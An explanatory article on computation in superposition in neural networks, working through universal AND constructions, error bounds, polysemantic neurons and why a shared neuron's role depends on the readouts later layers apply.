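# Computation in superposition and what it means for explaining a neuron's role

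## What does it mean to compute more features than there are neurons?

In computation in superposition, one layer of an artificial neural network computes more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each neuron helps compute many properties, and later parts of the network recover each property by combining the outputs of many neurons. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run. Much of the work in that field involves examining neurons one at a time and asking what each is for. If each neuron helps compute many properties, it may not have a single purpose to find.

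### Neurons, features and readouts

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In the models discussed here, that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A layer is a set of d neurons that receive the same inputs, and the list of their outputs on an input x is the layer's activation vector, a(x).

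A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes, such as "this text is in French". Most of the theory treats features as true or false, 1 or 0. The term is loosely defined. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively used the last definition. Below, m is the number of input features and s is the largest number present on any one input. Features are sparse when s is far smaller than m, as seems true of many properties of text. For example, most words do not refer to Martin Luther King.

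Later parts of the network (a neuron in the next layer, an attention head, the output) take weighted sums of the layer's neurons. We call each of these parts a reader, and we call the vector of weights it uses to read a feature that feature's readout vector. When features share neurons, a readout for one feature also picks up something from the others. This error is called interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It represents three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions with the arrows (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which each have length 1 and are 120° apart. The layer holds the sum of the arrows for the features that are present, and each feature's arrow is also its readout vector.

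| Features present | Vector held | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With A alone, the interference on B and C is negative, so a ReLU after the readout removes it and the answer is exact. With A and B together, the readout gives the right two features, but at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the vector is the same as for an empty input, so no function of the vector can distinguish the two cases. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. This restriction is looser in higher dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

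### Storing features and computing new ones

The layer in that example only stored three existing features in two dimensions and recovered them, which is what "superposition" originally meant. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to do the same with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

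Computing a feature means producing one that could not already be read out, such as "A and B are both present". No weighted sum can do this accurately. Let x be 1 if A is present and 0 otherwise, and define y the same way for B. For any weighted sum αx + βy + c, the values on (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the values on (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the AND of x and y, the first total should be 1 and the second 0. The errors on the four inputs must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more in size. The sum (x + y)/2 − 1/4 reaches this minimum, with an error of size 1/4 on every input.

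With an error of 1/4, a linear approximation to AND loses the information about which features are paired, which is what makes an AND useful. Suppose we add "x₁ and x₂" to "x₃ and x₄" using the best linear approximations. The result is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1/2, and it would be the same if the pairs were x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. Stacking more weighted sums on top does not help, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. A single neuron with a nonlinearity can compute the AND exactly, since ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.

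That solution uses one neuron for each AND. A thousand input features form 499,500 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair this way would take 499,500 neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler and colleagues, 2025) says that a layer computes in superposition when its number of neurons, d, is smaller than its number of output features, m′. This is possible only if the output features share neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a layer can compute the AND of every pair at once, a task the paper calls universal AND, with far fewer neurons than pairs.

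### Readable and merely separable

Counting computed features requires a rule for when a feature counts as computed. Hänni and colleagues use a strict one. A feature f is readable to within ε if there is one fixed readout vector r, with a constant term if needed, such that

|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε for every allowed input x.

The allowed inputs are usually those with at most s features present. The same readout must work for all of them, with an error within ε on every input, not just on average. If ε is below 1/2, rounding the readout gives the feature's exact truth value.

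Interpretability research more commonly uses a weaker standard, linear separability. A feature is linearly separable if some readout gives a higher number on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it. But the AND of x and y already passes this test in the raw input, because x + y is 2 when both are present and at most 1 otherwise. By that standard, a network has computed every such AND before its first neuron does anything. Requiring an ε below 1/4 rules this out, by the argument above.

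Separability also permits arbitrarily small gaps, which are hard to compute with. Hänni and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are points in a square, both coordinates running from −1 to 1, and two separable features, "the first coordinate is positive" and "the second coordinate is positive". A layer with finite weights barely changes its output as a coordinate moves from −0.001 to 0.001, so no readout can jump from near 0 to near 1 in between. The example therefore shows that no layer makes the AND of the two features readable to within any ε below 1/2. Hänni and colleagues also conclude that no layer makes the AND separable, which is too strong. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and it equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which three ReLU neurons can supply.

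Readable features, by contrast, can be used in further computation. If x and y are each readable to within ε, a neuron can add the two readouts, subtract 1 and apply ReLU. The sum is off by less than 2ε, and ReLU never enlarges an error, so the neuron computes the AND to within 2ε. The next layer can use that result as long as the accumulated error is still small enough.

How many features fit into a layer depends heavily on which standard applies. Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU after the readout and scored their networks by average squared error. Shi and colleagues show what this can hide with an example in which a single number h stores two features as the first minus the second. Suppose each feature is present on one input in a hundred, independently. Reading them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) fails only when both are present, which happens on one input in ten thousand, and captures about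 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout captures half, however rare the features are. If the readout must be correct on every input, the scheme fails once both features may occur together, because h is 0 both when neither is present and when both are.

### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons in image networks respond to one recognizable thing, such as curves. Others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret. Interest in superposition began with this problem. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

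Superposition would explain this. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when there are more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several. It considers a setting where far fewer features are active at once than there are neurons, and there are far fewer neurons than features. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, likewise note that a network computing in superposition must have polysemantic neurons.

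Neurons that each respond to several features don't necessarily represent more features than there are neurons. For example, if two neurons store two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating the axes by 45° gives one feature per axis. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the overlap between feature directions, regardless of how individual neurons respond.

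A ReLU can distort rotated features. When only the feature stored along (0.71, −0.71) is present, the second neuron's total is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. A large enough positive bias prevents this, and Elhage and colleagues saw trained networks use such a bias when their task was only to pass features through a ReLU layer. So rotation probably explains mixed responses better where a layer carries information than where it has to transform it.

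Polysemantic neurons have other possible explanations besides superposition. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), as reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found polysemantic neurons even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can put two features on the same neuron, and the training penalty or noise can then keep them there. Some of a neuron's apparent meanings may also not be real. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the inputs that most activate a random direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a trained neuron. Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a real network. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, and even weaker evidence of computation in superposition.

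### When a neuron fires and what it is for

The standard way to study a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it and look for what they have in common. This shows the neuron's firing condition, which is the set of inputs on which it is active. Its incoming weights and bias, together with whatever feeds them, completely determine this condition. The neuron's role is separate, and here it means what the neuron contributes to the features that readers extract from the layer.

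For the neuron ReLU(A + B − 1), the two answers are hard to tell apart, because the neuron fires when A and B are both present and its obvious use is to indicate that. With a third input, the neuron becomes ReLU(A + B + C − 1) and fires when at least two of the three features are present. A later computation can still use it to detect "A and B" by averaging it with other neurons that also have weights on A and B but whose remaining weights fall on different features. When A and C are present without B, this neuron fires but most of the others don't, so the average stays low.

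A different network could have exactly the same layer but readouts that extract "B and C" and never "A and B". The neuron would have the same incoming weights and be active on the same inputs. But its activity on A and B, which was the signal in the first network, would now be interference that the readouts have to average away. Studying the neuron's inputs or its firing would not reveal this difference.

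The claim examined here, which generalizes this observation, is that in models where a layer computes in superposition, explaining what a neuron is for requires knowing which readouts the later parts of the network apply, as well as the neuron itself. Whether this also holds for trained networks is an empirical question, because it depends on whether they share neurons among features in this way.

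Elhage and colleagues mostly studied how networks store features, but they also trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per feature, but when the features were sparse enough, every neuron served many of them. Theoretical results followed in 2024. Hänni and colleagues gave a construction for universal AND, and Adler and Shavit proved that, for certain families of tasks, computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, then moved from single logic gates to packing whole small networks into a larger one. Trained examples have been more contentious. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of universal AND, whereas the 2024 constructions are sparse. Also in 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a network that seemed to compute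 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and penalized the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The 50 neurons then appeared to share the work.

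## How can a few neurons compute the AND of every pair of features?

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) introduced universal AND as a test of how much one layer can compute. The input is a list of m true-or-false features, at most s of which are true. The layer must make the AND of every pair readable to within ε, using as few neurons as possible. A vision model might use an AND to detect cars, by combining "wheels at the bottom of the image" with "windows at the top". ANDs can also be used to build other functions, since any true-or-false function of a few features is a weighted sum of ANDs of different sizes. For instance, "exactly one of x and y" is x + y − 2(x AND y).

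The obvious solution, one neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) per pair, takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hardly any of them fire on a given input. If three features are present, only the neurons for their three pairs fire, and the other 499,497 output zero.

### Sharing neurons at random

The solution that needs fewer neurons connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each weight is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every bias is −1. If k of a neuron's features are present, the neuron outputs ReLU(k − 1), which is 0 when k is 0 or 1, 1 when k is 2, and 2 when k is 3. So the neuron fires when any two or more of its features are present.

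The readout for "A and B" averages the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both A and B. If there are n of these neurons, the readout vector has entries of 1/n for them and 0 for all others.

With m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of p = 0.05, each neuron connects to 50 features on average. Those 50 features form 1,225 pairs, and the neuron fires when both features in any pair are active. Each feature connects to about 500 neurons, and each pair of features shares about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons. The layer therefore computes 499,500 ANDs with 10,000 neurons, or about 50 ANDs per neuron.

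If only A and B are present, the 25 neurons connected to both features output 1 and the rest output 0, so the readout for "A and B" is exactly 1. If A and C are present but B is not, the 25 or so neurons connected to both A and C output 1. About one in twenty of the neurons in the "A and B" readout also connects to C, so their average output is about 0.05 when it should be 0.

The number of neurons per pair, dp², and the typical interference from one extra feature, p, don't depend on the number of input features, m. Adding input features makes each neuron respond to more pairs, but the readouts typically don't get worse as long as the number of features present stays the same. m matters only because more pairs mean more chances for an unlucky draw. In the example, the chance that a given pair shares no neuron is about 1 in 70 billion, so all 499,500 pairs are almost certainly covered. With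 a million features there would be 500 billion pairs, and about seven of them would have no neuron.

This is why the required width grows so slowly. Hänni and colleagues, who expanded the original post into a paper, prove that for fixed s and large enough m, a single layer with width of order log⁸ m/ε² can make every AND readable to within ε. Their result assumes that each feature has its own input coordinate.

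### How large are the errors?

The error depends on how many of the pair's two features are present. In the table, k is the number of other present features that connect to a given neuron in the readout. The averages are for p = 0.05.

| Features present | Output of a neuron in the readout | Correct answer | Average readout | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and s − 2 others | 1 + k | 1 | 1 + (s − 2)p | 1.05 | 1.15 |
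| A or B, and s − 1 others | k | 0 | (s − 1)p | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| neither, and s others | ReLU(k − 1) | 0 | about s(s − 1)p²/2 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

If A and B are both present, every neuron in the readout is already on, and each additional feature connected to a neuron adds 1 to that neuron's output. If only one of them is present, each neuron is exactly at its threshold, so one additional connected feature turns it on. If neither is present, a neuron turns on only when two other features connected to it are present, which happens much less often.

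All these errors are positive, because a neuron in the readout can only output too much. Subtracting a constant from the readout can therefore halve the largest error.

A small p gives better readouts on average, but it leaves few neurons to average over. *Compressed Computation* estimates that the variance of the readout is proportional to s(1 − p)/(dp), which grows as p shrinks. In the example, when A and two features other than B are present, the readout for "A and B" averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

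The worst cases are much worse than that. There are about half a billion ways to choose a pair and a third feature. A binomial calculation gives roughly 60 in which at least half of the pair's neurons also connect to the third feature. If the third feature is present with just one member of such a pair, the readout is 0.5 or more instead of 0, which is enough for rounding to fail. The weights are fixed once drawn, so the error recurs whenever that combination appears. Widening the layer to 40,000 neurons with the same p gives each pair about 100 neurons and reduces the worst error from a single extra feature to about a quarter.

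To guard against unlucky draws, Vaintrob and colleagues make p a little larger than covering every pair requires. They set p = log² m/√d, so each pair shares about log⁴ m neurons. The chance that a pair shares far more or far fewer neurons than average then falls faster than the number of pairs grows. For each of the three cases, they give the expected error and a larger bound that almost certainly holds for all pairs and all allowed inputs at once. The strict standard of readability needs the larger bound.

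### Were the ANDs already there?

A weighted sum of the inputs already gives every AND to within 1/4 without the layer, but Vaintrob and colleagues argue that an error that large stops later layers from building on the result.

The best linear approximation to the sum of "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and x₄" is 1/2 both when x₁ and x₂ are present and when x₁ and x₃ are, although the correct answers are 1 and 0. In the 10,000-neuron layer, adding the readouts for the two pairs gives about 1.00 in the first case and about 0.10 in the second, so a neuron in the next layer can easily distinguish the two cases.

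The nonlinear layer therefore adds precision, and how much is needed depends on how many readouts a later computation combines. A sum of k readouts can accumulate k errors. If the errors are all positive, as they are here, the sum is reliable only when ε is small compared with 1/k. An error of 0.1 per AND is fine for a computation that combines two or three ANDs, but not for one that combines fifty.

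### ANDs of three features from the same layer

One way to make the same neurons compute ANDs of more than two features is to raise the threshold. With a bias of −2, a neuron fires only when at least three of its features are present. The AND of three particular features can then be read by averaging the neurons that connect to all three. Hänni and colleagues use this version, with n features in each AND and a bias of 1 − n.

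Another method keeps the bias at −1 and changes only the readout. Write R(A, B) for the average over the neurons that connect to A and B, and R(A, B, C) for the average over those that connect to all three. Then "A and B and C" is approximately

R(A, B) + R(A, C) + R(B, C) − R(A, B, C).

When all three features are present, the first three terms are each about 1 and the last is 2, so the total is 1. When exactly two are present, one of the first three terms is about 1 and the last is 1, so the total is 0. When only one is present, every term is about 0. In this version, the layer that computes pairs also computes triples with the same weights.

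Three features share fewer neurons than two do. With d = 10,000 and p = 0.05, three features share only 1.25 neurons on average, and more than a quarter of triples share none. Raising that average to 25 requires increasing p to about 0.14, but then each extra feature adds about 0.14 to the readout for a pair instead of 0.05.

### When the inputs are in superposition too

The construction so far assumes that each of the m features has its own input coordinate. Inside a deep network, the previous layer usually won't provide that, because it may itself hold more features than it has dimensions. Suppose the input layer also has d dimensions and represents the m features as random vectors of length 1. We can then connect a neuron to one feature by using that feature's readout vector as the neuron's weights, or to many features by using the sum of their readout vectors.

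The problem is that a neuron now picks up a little interference from every feature it connects to, including those that are absent. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, positive or negative. A neuron connects to about mp features, so a single present feature that is not among them still disturbs the neuron's input by about

√(mp) × 1/√d = √(mp/d).

The bias of −1 keeps the neuron from firing as long as the interference is well below 1, which requires mp to be well below d. But p cannot be much smaller than 1/√d, or some pairs would share no neurons. Together, these conditions require m/√d to be less than d, so m must be less than about d^(3/2), ignoring logarithms. With more features, neurons start to fire when none of their features is present. Universal AND on m features in superposition therefore needs a width of about m^(2/3).

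The disturbance has a modest effect in the example. Each neuron connects to 50 features and each overlap is about 0.01, so with three features present the disturbance is about 0.12. It matters most for a neuron connected to exactly one of the present features, because that neuron's input total is at the threshold and the ReLU passes the positive half of the disturbance. With A and two features other than B present, the readout for "A and B" rises from about 0.10 to about 0.14.

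Hänni and colleagues give two different answers for the required width. Ignoring logarithms, it is m^(2/3) in their abstract, which agrees with this derivation, but √m/ε² in their Theorem 2. Shi and colleagues repeat the second figure in their survey. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 neurons and √m is 1,000. In the proof sketch for Theorem 2, Hänni and colleagues use the construction just described and say that careful tracking of the errors gives √m, but they don't show the calculation. The estimate above doesn't support √m. With 1,000 neurons and a million features, each neuron would have to connect to about 32,000 features, and the disturbance from one present feature would be about 5.6, far more than the bias can suppress.

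It may still be possible to reach √m, but not by preventing each neuron from misfiring. A readout could tolerate neurons that misfire and average out the disturbance over more of them. In the same paper's result on layers with random weights, m can grow as any fixed power of d.

The limit also depends on the nonlinear function. The AND of two true-or-false features x and y is their product, which equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore consider neurons that square their input. If the features lie in r dimensions, about r² such neurons supply every quadratic function of those dimensions, including the product of any two feature readouts. The number of features can then be exponential in r, or in √d. Vaintrob and colleagues were surprised by the size of this advantage over ReLU neurons and left open whether it is real or they had just not found the best ReLU construction.

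### Computing only chosen pairs

The d^(3/2) limit makes it hard to stack universal AND layers. If the first layer receives d separate features, it makes about d²/2 ANDs readable, which is too many for a second universal AND layer. But a network would rarely need every pair, since most combinations of features aren't meaningful.

The targeted version starts with a list of the pairs worth computing. Each listed pair gets its own small random set of neurons, and both of its features connect to every neuron in that set. A feature therefore connects to the neurons of every listed pair it belongs to. To read the AND of a listed pair, we average the activations of the neurons in its set. Unlisted pairs get no neurons of their own, although their two features may connect to some of the same neurons by chance.

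For example, suppose 10,000 neurons have to compute 100,000 listed pairs among 100,000 features in superposition, with 25 neurons per pair. Each neuron then helps compute about 250 pairs and connects to about 500 features, and one present feature disturbs it by about 0.22. Universal AND with p = 0.05 would connect each neuron to 5,000 features and raise the disturbance to about 0.71. The targeted neuron still fires when any two of its 500 features are present, which covers about 125,000 pairs, including the 250 it was assigned to.

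The same noise limit of about d connections per neuron now restricts the number of listed pairs rather than the number of features. If each pair has n neurons, a list of L pairs gives each neuron about 2nL/d connections, so L can be at most about d²/(2n). Vaintrob and colleagues conclude that a layer can compute roughly one chosen AND for each of its weights, even if the number of input features grows faster than any power of d. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the minimum width that *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* proves for tasks of this kind.

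Busy features, those that appear in very many pairs, are a problem because the sets of neurons for their pairs together cover most of the layer. When a busy feature is present, it therefore pushes neurons all over the layer closer to firing. Hänni and colleagues solve this by splitting the list of pairs into groups, each matching a smaller set of busy features with a larger set of others. Within a group, they divide the neurons into blocks, one for each busy feature, and draw the neurons for a pair from the block of its busy member. They also give the connections random signs and read each pair only from the neurons in its set where both signs are positive, about a quarter of them. The resulting error is of order s/√d, again up to logarithms.

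Errors still accumulate from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers. A correction layer uses a staircase function built from ReLUs to round each value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, which removes any error smaller than 1/3. They state that a network of width about m^(2/3)s² and depth 2L can then imitate a logic circuit with m features at each of its L stages. This holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most s features are present at every stage. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

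### How far the theorems are from usable sizes

The theorems describe what happens as m grows without limit, but at realistic sizes the logarithmic factors dominate. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m, using base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. If ε is 0.2, dividing by ε² raises this to more than 600 billion neurons, whereas one neuron per pair would take only 500 billion. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving at this size.

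Some of this is slack in the proof. The larger of the two error terms that Hänni and colleagues derive is of order s² log² m/√d. For a fixed s, a width of order log⁴ m/ε², rather than log⁸ m/ε², is enough to bring this term below ε. With a million features, log⁴ m is about 160,000.

The recommended p is not usable at small sizes either. For m = 1,000 and d = 10,000, the formula log² m/√d gives 0.48 with natural logarithms, so each further present feature would add about 0.48 to the readout. Lowering p to 0.05 with this formula would take about 911,000 neurons, nearly twice the number of pairs. The worked example saves neurons only because each pair gets 25 of them and a few combinations are allowed to fail.

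Unsigned notes titled *Computation in Superposition* test the construction with sizes from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a small language model: about 500 neurons (d), 4,000 features (m), and 10 to 20 features present at once (s). To keep interference low, p must be well below 1/s, which is between 0.05 and 0.1. To give every pair at least one neuron, p must be above √(2 log m/d), or about 0.18, so no value of p meets both conditions. With p = 0.03, only 36% of the pairs would share at least one neuron. Vaintrob and colleagues expect that any real network computing in a similar way would have to differ from their construction in important respects to keep its errors low.

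## Why does a shared neuron's role depend on what is read from it?

In a universal AND layer, only the readout vectors are specific to particular pairs of features, so we can't tell from a neuron's incoming weights which of its pairs the network uses it for.

A three-feature example makes this precise. It is a derivation, not a published result, but it is only a smaller version of the construction by Hänni and colleagues, and every step is arithmetic.

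### One neuron and three pairs

Let N be the neuron ReLU(A + B + C − 1). Three readers extract "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C" from the layer. Each reader averages n neurons, including N. The other n − 1 neurons in each average connect to both features of the reader's pair but not to the third. They may also connect to other features, which we assume are absent.

Suppose A and B are present and C is absent. N and the other neurons in the average for "A and B" all output 1, so that reading is 1, which is correct. The other neurons in the average for "A and C" receive only A, which brings them up to their threshold but not over it, so they output 0. Because N still outputs 1, the reading is 1/n when it should be 0. The reading for "B and C" is wrong by the same amount. N's output therefore contributes 1/n of the correct reading and all of the error in the other two.

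The table gives the readings for n = 5, with N in place and with its output set to zero.

| Features present | Output of N | "A and B" | "A and C" | "B and C" | The three readings without N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

In their proof, Hänni and colleagues split the total that reaches a neuron into a part for one pair and interference from all the other features. For N and the pair "A and B", the split is (A + B − 1) + C. The same total also equals (A + C − 1) + B and (B + C − 1) + A, so we can say which terms are signal and which are interference only after choosing a readout. In the layer with 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, a neuron with 50 features has 1,225 such splits, one for each pair.

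### The same neuron with different readers

Now keep N and the rest of the layer exactly as they are, and change what later parts of the network read.

| What the readers extract | When A and B are present, N supplies | When A and C are present, N supplies |
|---|---|---|
| all three pairs | 1/n of the correct reading for "A and B", and an error of 1/n in the other two | 1/n of the correct reading for "A and C", and an error of 1/n in the other two |
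| only "A and B" | 1/n of the correct reading | an error of 1/n |
| N alone, with a weight of 1 | the whole correct answer | the whole correct answer |

In the network that reads only "A and B", much of N's activity is useless. If the three pairs are equally common, two thirds of the cases where exactly two of N's features are present produce only interference. In the network that reads N alone and checks whether the result is above 1/2, N detects "at least two of A, B and C" and is right every time it fires.

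N has the same incoming weights, the same bias and the same firing condition in all three networks.

Even someone who knew all the weights into and out of N could not tell whether it helps to compute "A and B" or "A and C". In a network that reads only "A and B", the weight from N to the reader is 1/n, and it is the same in a network that reads only "A and C". The networks differ only in the other n − 1 neurons that the reader averages with N.

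*Compressed Computation* supports this step with a trained network in which each neuron has a weight on every input, and each weight takes one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs x and y, the neurons fall into four groups by their weights on x and y. The paper shows that different weighted sums of the groups give different logical functions of x and y, with no change to the layer. The table below shows two of these functions. The outputs assume a bias of 0.05 and leave out the effect of other inputs, and each readout weight applies to the average output of a group.

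| Weights on x and y | Output: neither present | x only | y only | both | Readout weight for "x and y" | Readout weight for "exactly one of x and y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 6.7 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 | 6.7 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −13.3 |

The neurons with two positive weights are most active when x and y are both present, so they look like detectors for "x and y". But they contribute nothing to a readout that extracts "exactly one of x and y".

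The neurons with two negative weights are active only when x and y are both absent, yet the readout for "x and y" gives them a positive weight. On their own, they raise the reading by 0.2 when it should be 0. But when neither feature is present, the two mixed groups together lower the reading by 0.4, and the group with two positive weights raises it by only 0.2. The neurons with two negative weights add the remaining 0.2 needed to bring the total to zero. This role can't be inferred from the inputs that activate them.

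The general point is older than the idea of superposition. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to work out the curvature of surfaces from images of simple shapes. Its units developed receptive fields (the patterns of input that drive a unit) much like those of neurons in the visual cortex, which neuroscientists commonly thought detected edges or bars. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a receptive field alone is a poor guide to a neuron's function, and that one should also look at its "projective field", the connections it makes to later stages. Their result shows that the same responses are compatible with detecting edges or bars and with computing curvature, but it doesn't show that the cortical neurons compute curvature.

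Computation in superposition makes a neuron's role harder to explain because one neuron can have many roles at once, and its own outgoing connections may not be enough to identify them.

### What a reader receives

In general, a reader that extracts a feature f with readout vector r receives

r · a(x) = r₁a₁(x) + r₂a₂(x) + … + r_d a_d(x),

where aᵢ(x) is the output of neuron i on the input x. The contribution of neuron i is c = rᵢaᵢ(x), its readout weight times its activation. The incoming weights and the input determine the activation. They say nothing about the readout weight.

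Even c doesn't tell us whether the neuron helps. Let e be the error of the whole reading, r · a(x) − f(x). Without the neuron, the error would be e − c, so removing it changes the squared error by

(e − c)² − e² = c² − 2ec.

If the reading is exact, its error e (the reading minus the correct value) is 0, and removing any active neuron with a nonzero readout weight makes the reading worse. If a neuron's contribution c is positive, the neuron improves the reading only when e is less than c/2. Suppose "A and C" is read from neurons including N. When A and B are present but C is not, e and c are both 1/n, so N makes the reading worse. When all three features are present, c is 2/n and e is 1/n, so removing N changes the error from 1/n to −1/n and leaves its size unchanged.

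This derivation uses only the weighted sum, so it holds for any layer that later parts of a network read linearly, whether or not the layer computes in superposition. Superposition matters because it makes the other terms of the sum necessary. In a layer with one neuron per AND, each readout has a single nonzero weight, so there are no other terms.

In a real network, a neuron in the next layer may combine several features, in which case its incoming weights are a sum of several readout vectors. If it adds the readings for "A and B" and "A and C", its weight from N is 1/n + 1/n = 2/n. A neuron that uses twice the reading for "A and B" also has a weight of 2/n from N. To distinguish the two, we again have to look at the other neurons. The neuron that adds two features has weights of 1/n from the other neurons in both averages, whereas the neuron that doubles one feature has weights of 2/n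 from the other neurons in one average and none from those in the other.

The reader's own role depends in turn on what reads it. This chain ends at the network's output, where the task determines what the numbers stand for. An explanation that stops one layer after the shared neuron is therefore provisional. Shi and colleagues say a useful explanation should connect a representation with the computation that produces it and with the later computation that depends on it.

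### Why removing one neuron can mislead

A natural way to find a neuron's role is to set its output to zero and see what changes. For N, the answer depends on how we measure the change.

Suppose A and B are present. Removing N lowers the reading for "A and B" from 1 to 1 − 1/n, which makes it worse, and lowers the readings for "A and C" and "B and C" from 1/n to 0, which makes them better. If the readers round at 1/2, removing N changes no output when n is at least 3, because 1 − 1/n is still above 1/2 and 1/n was below it. N then appears to have no role. By total squared error, N does harm, because removing it halves the total from 2/n² to 1/n². Neither measure shows that N supplies a fair share of three correct features.

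The same arithmetic applies to the layer with 10,000 neurons, where each pair of features shares about 25 neurons. If a neuron has 50 features and only two of them, A and B, are present, it adds about 0.04 to the correct reading for "A and B" and to each of 1,224 readings that should be zero. Removing the neuron leaves the reading for "A and B" at 0.96, which still rounds to 1. The reading falls below 1/2 only after we remove 13 of the 25 neurons.

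Silencing the whole layer would even improve the total squared error. With only A and B present, the squares of the small errors in all the other readings add up to roughly 60. With the layer silenced, every reading would be 0 and the total would be 1, from the one AND that is true. Vaintrob and colleagues make the same point about average squared error. When almost all of the correct answers are zero, an output of all zeros can have a lower error than an output with small errors everywhere, although only the output with small errors is useful to a later computation.

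A test that removes neurons in groups would do better, but someone has to choose the groups. The 25 neurons for "A and B" are one of very many possible groups of 25, and they differ from the others because a readout vector averages them.

Removing one neuron is sometimes informative, though. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* (2026) builds a small network that recognizes eight famous athletes from a first name and a last name. Each of its six neurons connects to the first and last names of four athletes and has a bias of −1, so it fires when one of its first names appears with one of its last names. Each athlete's name activates three neurons. The output is the sum of all six activations minus 2.5, and a positive result means "famous".

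One of these neurons connects to the names of Babe Ruth, Serena Williams, Peyton Manning and Lionel Messi. It fires for all four, but also for "Peyton Ruth" and 11 other wrong combinations of their names. "Peyton Ruth" activates only two neurons in total and scores −0.5, so the network correctly rejects it. The other five neurons and the threshold prevent this neuron's false alarm from causing an error.

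If we remove this neuron, each of its four athletes scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the network no longer recognizes any of them. The results for the other athletes and the wrong combinations don't change. Removing the neuron therefore shows exactly which names it is needed for, because an athlete needs all three neurons to pass the threshold. The rounding readers of N tolerate the loss of one neuron, but the readers of the athletes' network don't, so the result of the test depends partly on the reader.

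A different output could be read from the same six neurons in the athletes' network. Babe Ruth is the only athlete who activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 together, so an output that adds those three and subtracts 2.5 would detect only him. For that output, neuron 1 firing on "Peyton Manning" would be interference, whereas for the original output it is a third of the correct answer. This second output is not in the post, but it follows from the weights given there.

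### Does each neuron just compute "at least two of these"?

Vaintrob and colleagues raise an objection to their own account. Each neuron in the layer counts how many of its features are present and subtracts 1, stopping at 0, and this already describes the neuron completely. A layer of d neurons computes d such functions, so this description involves no superposition. Perhaps these functions are the natural units for understanding the network, however odd they look to us, and the ANDs are merely something we can obtain by averaging them.

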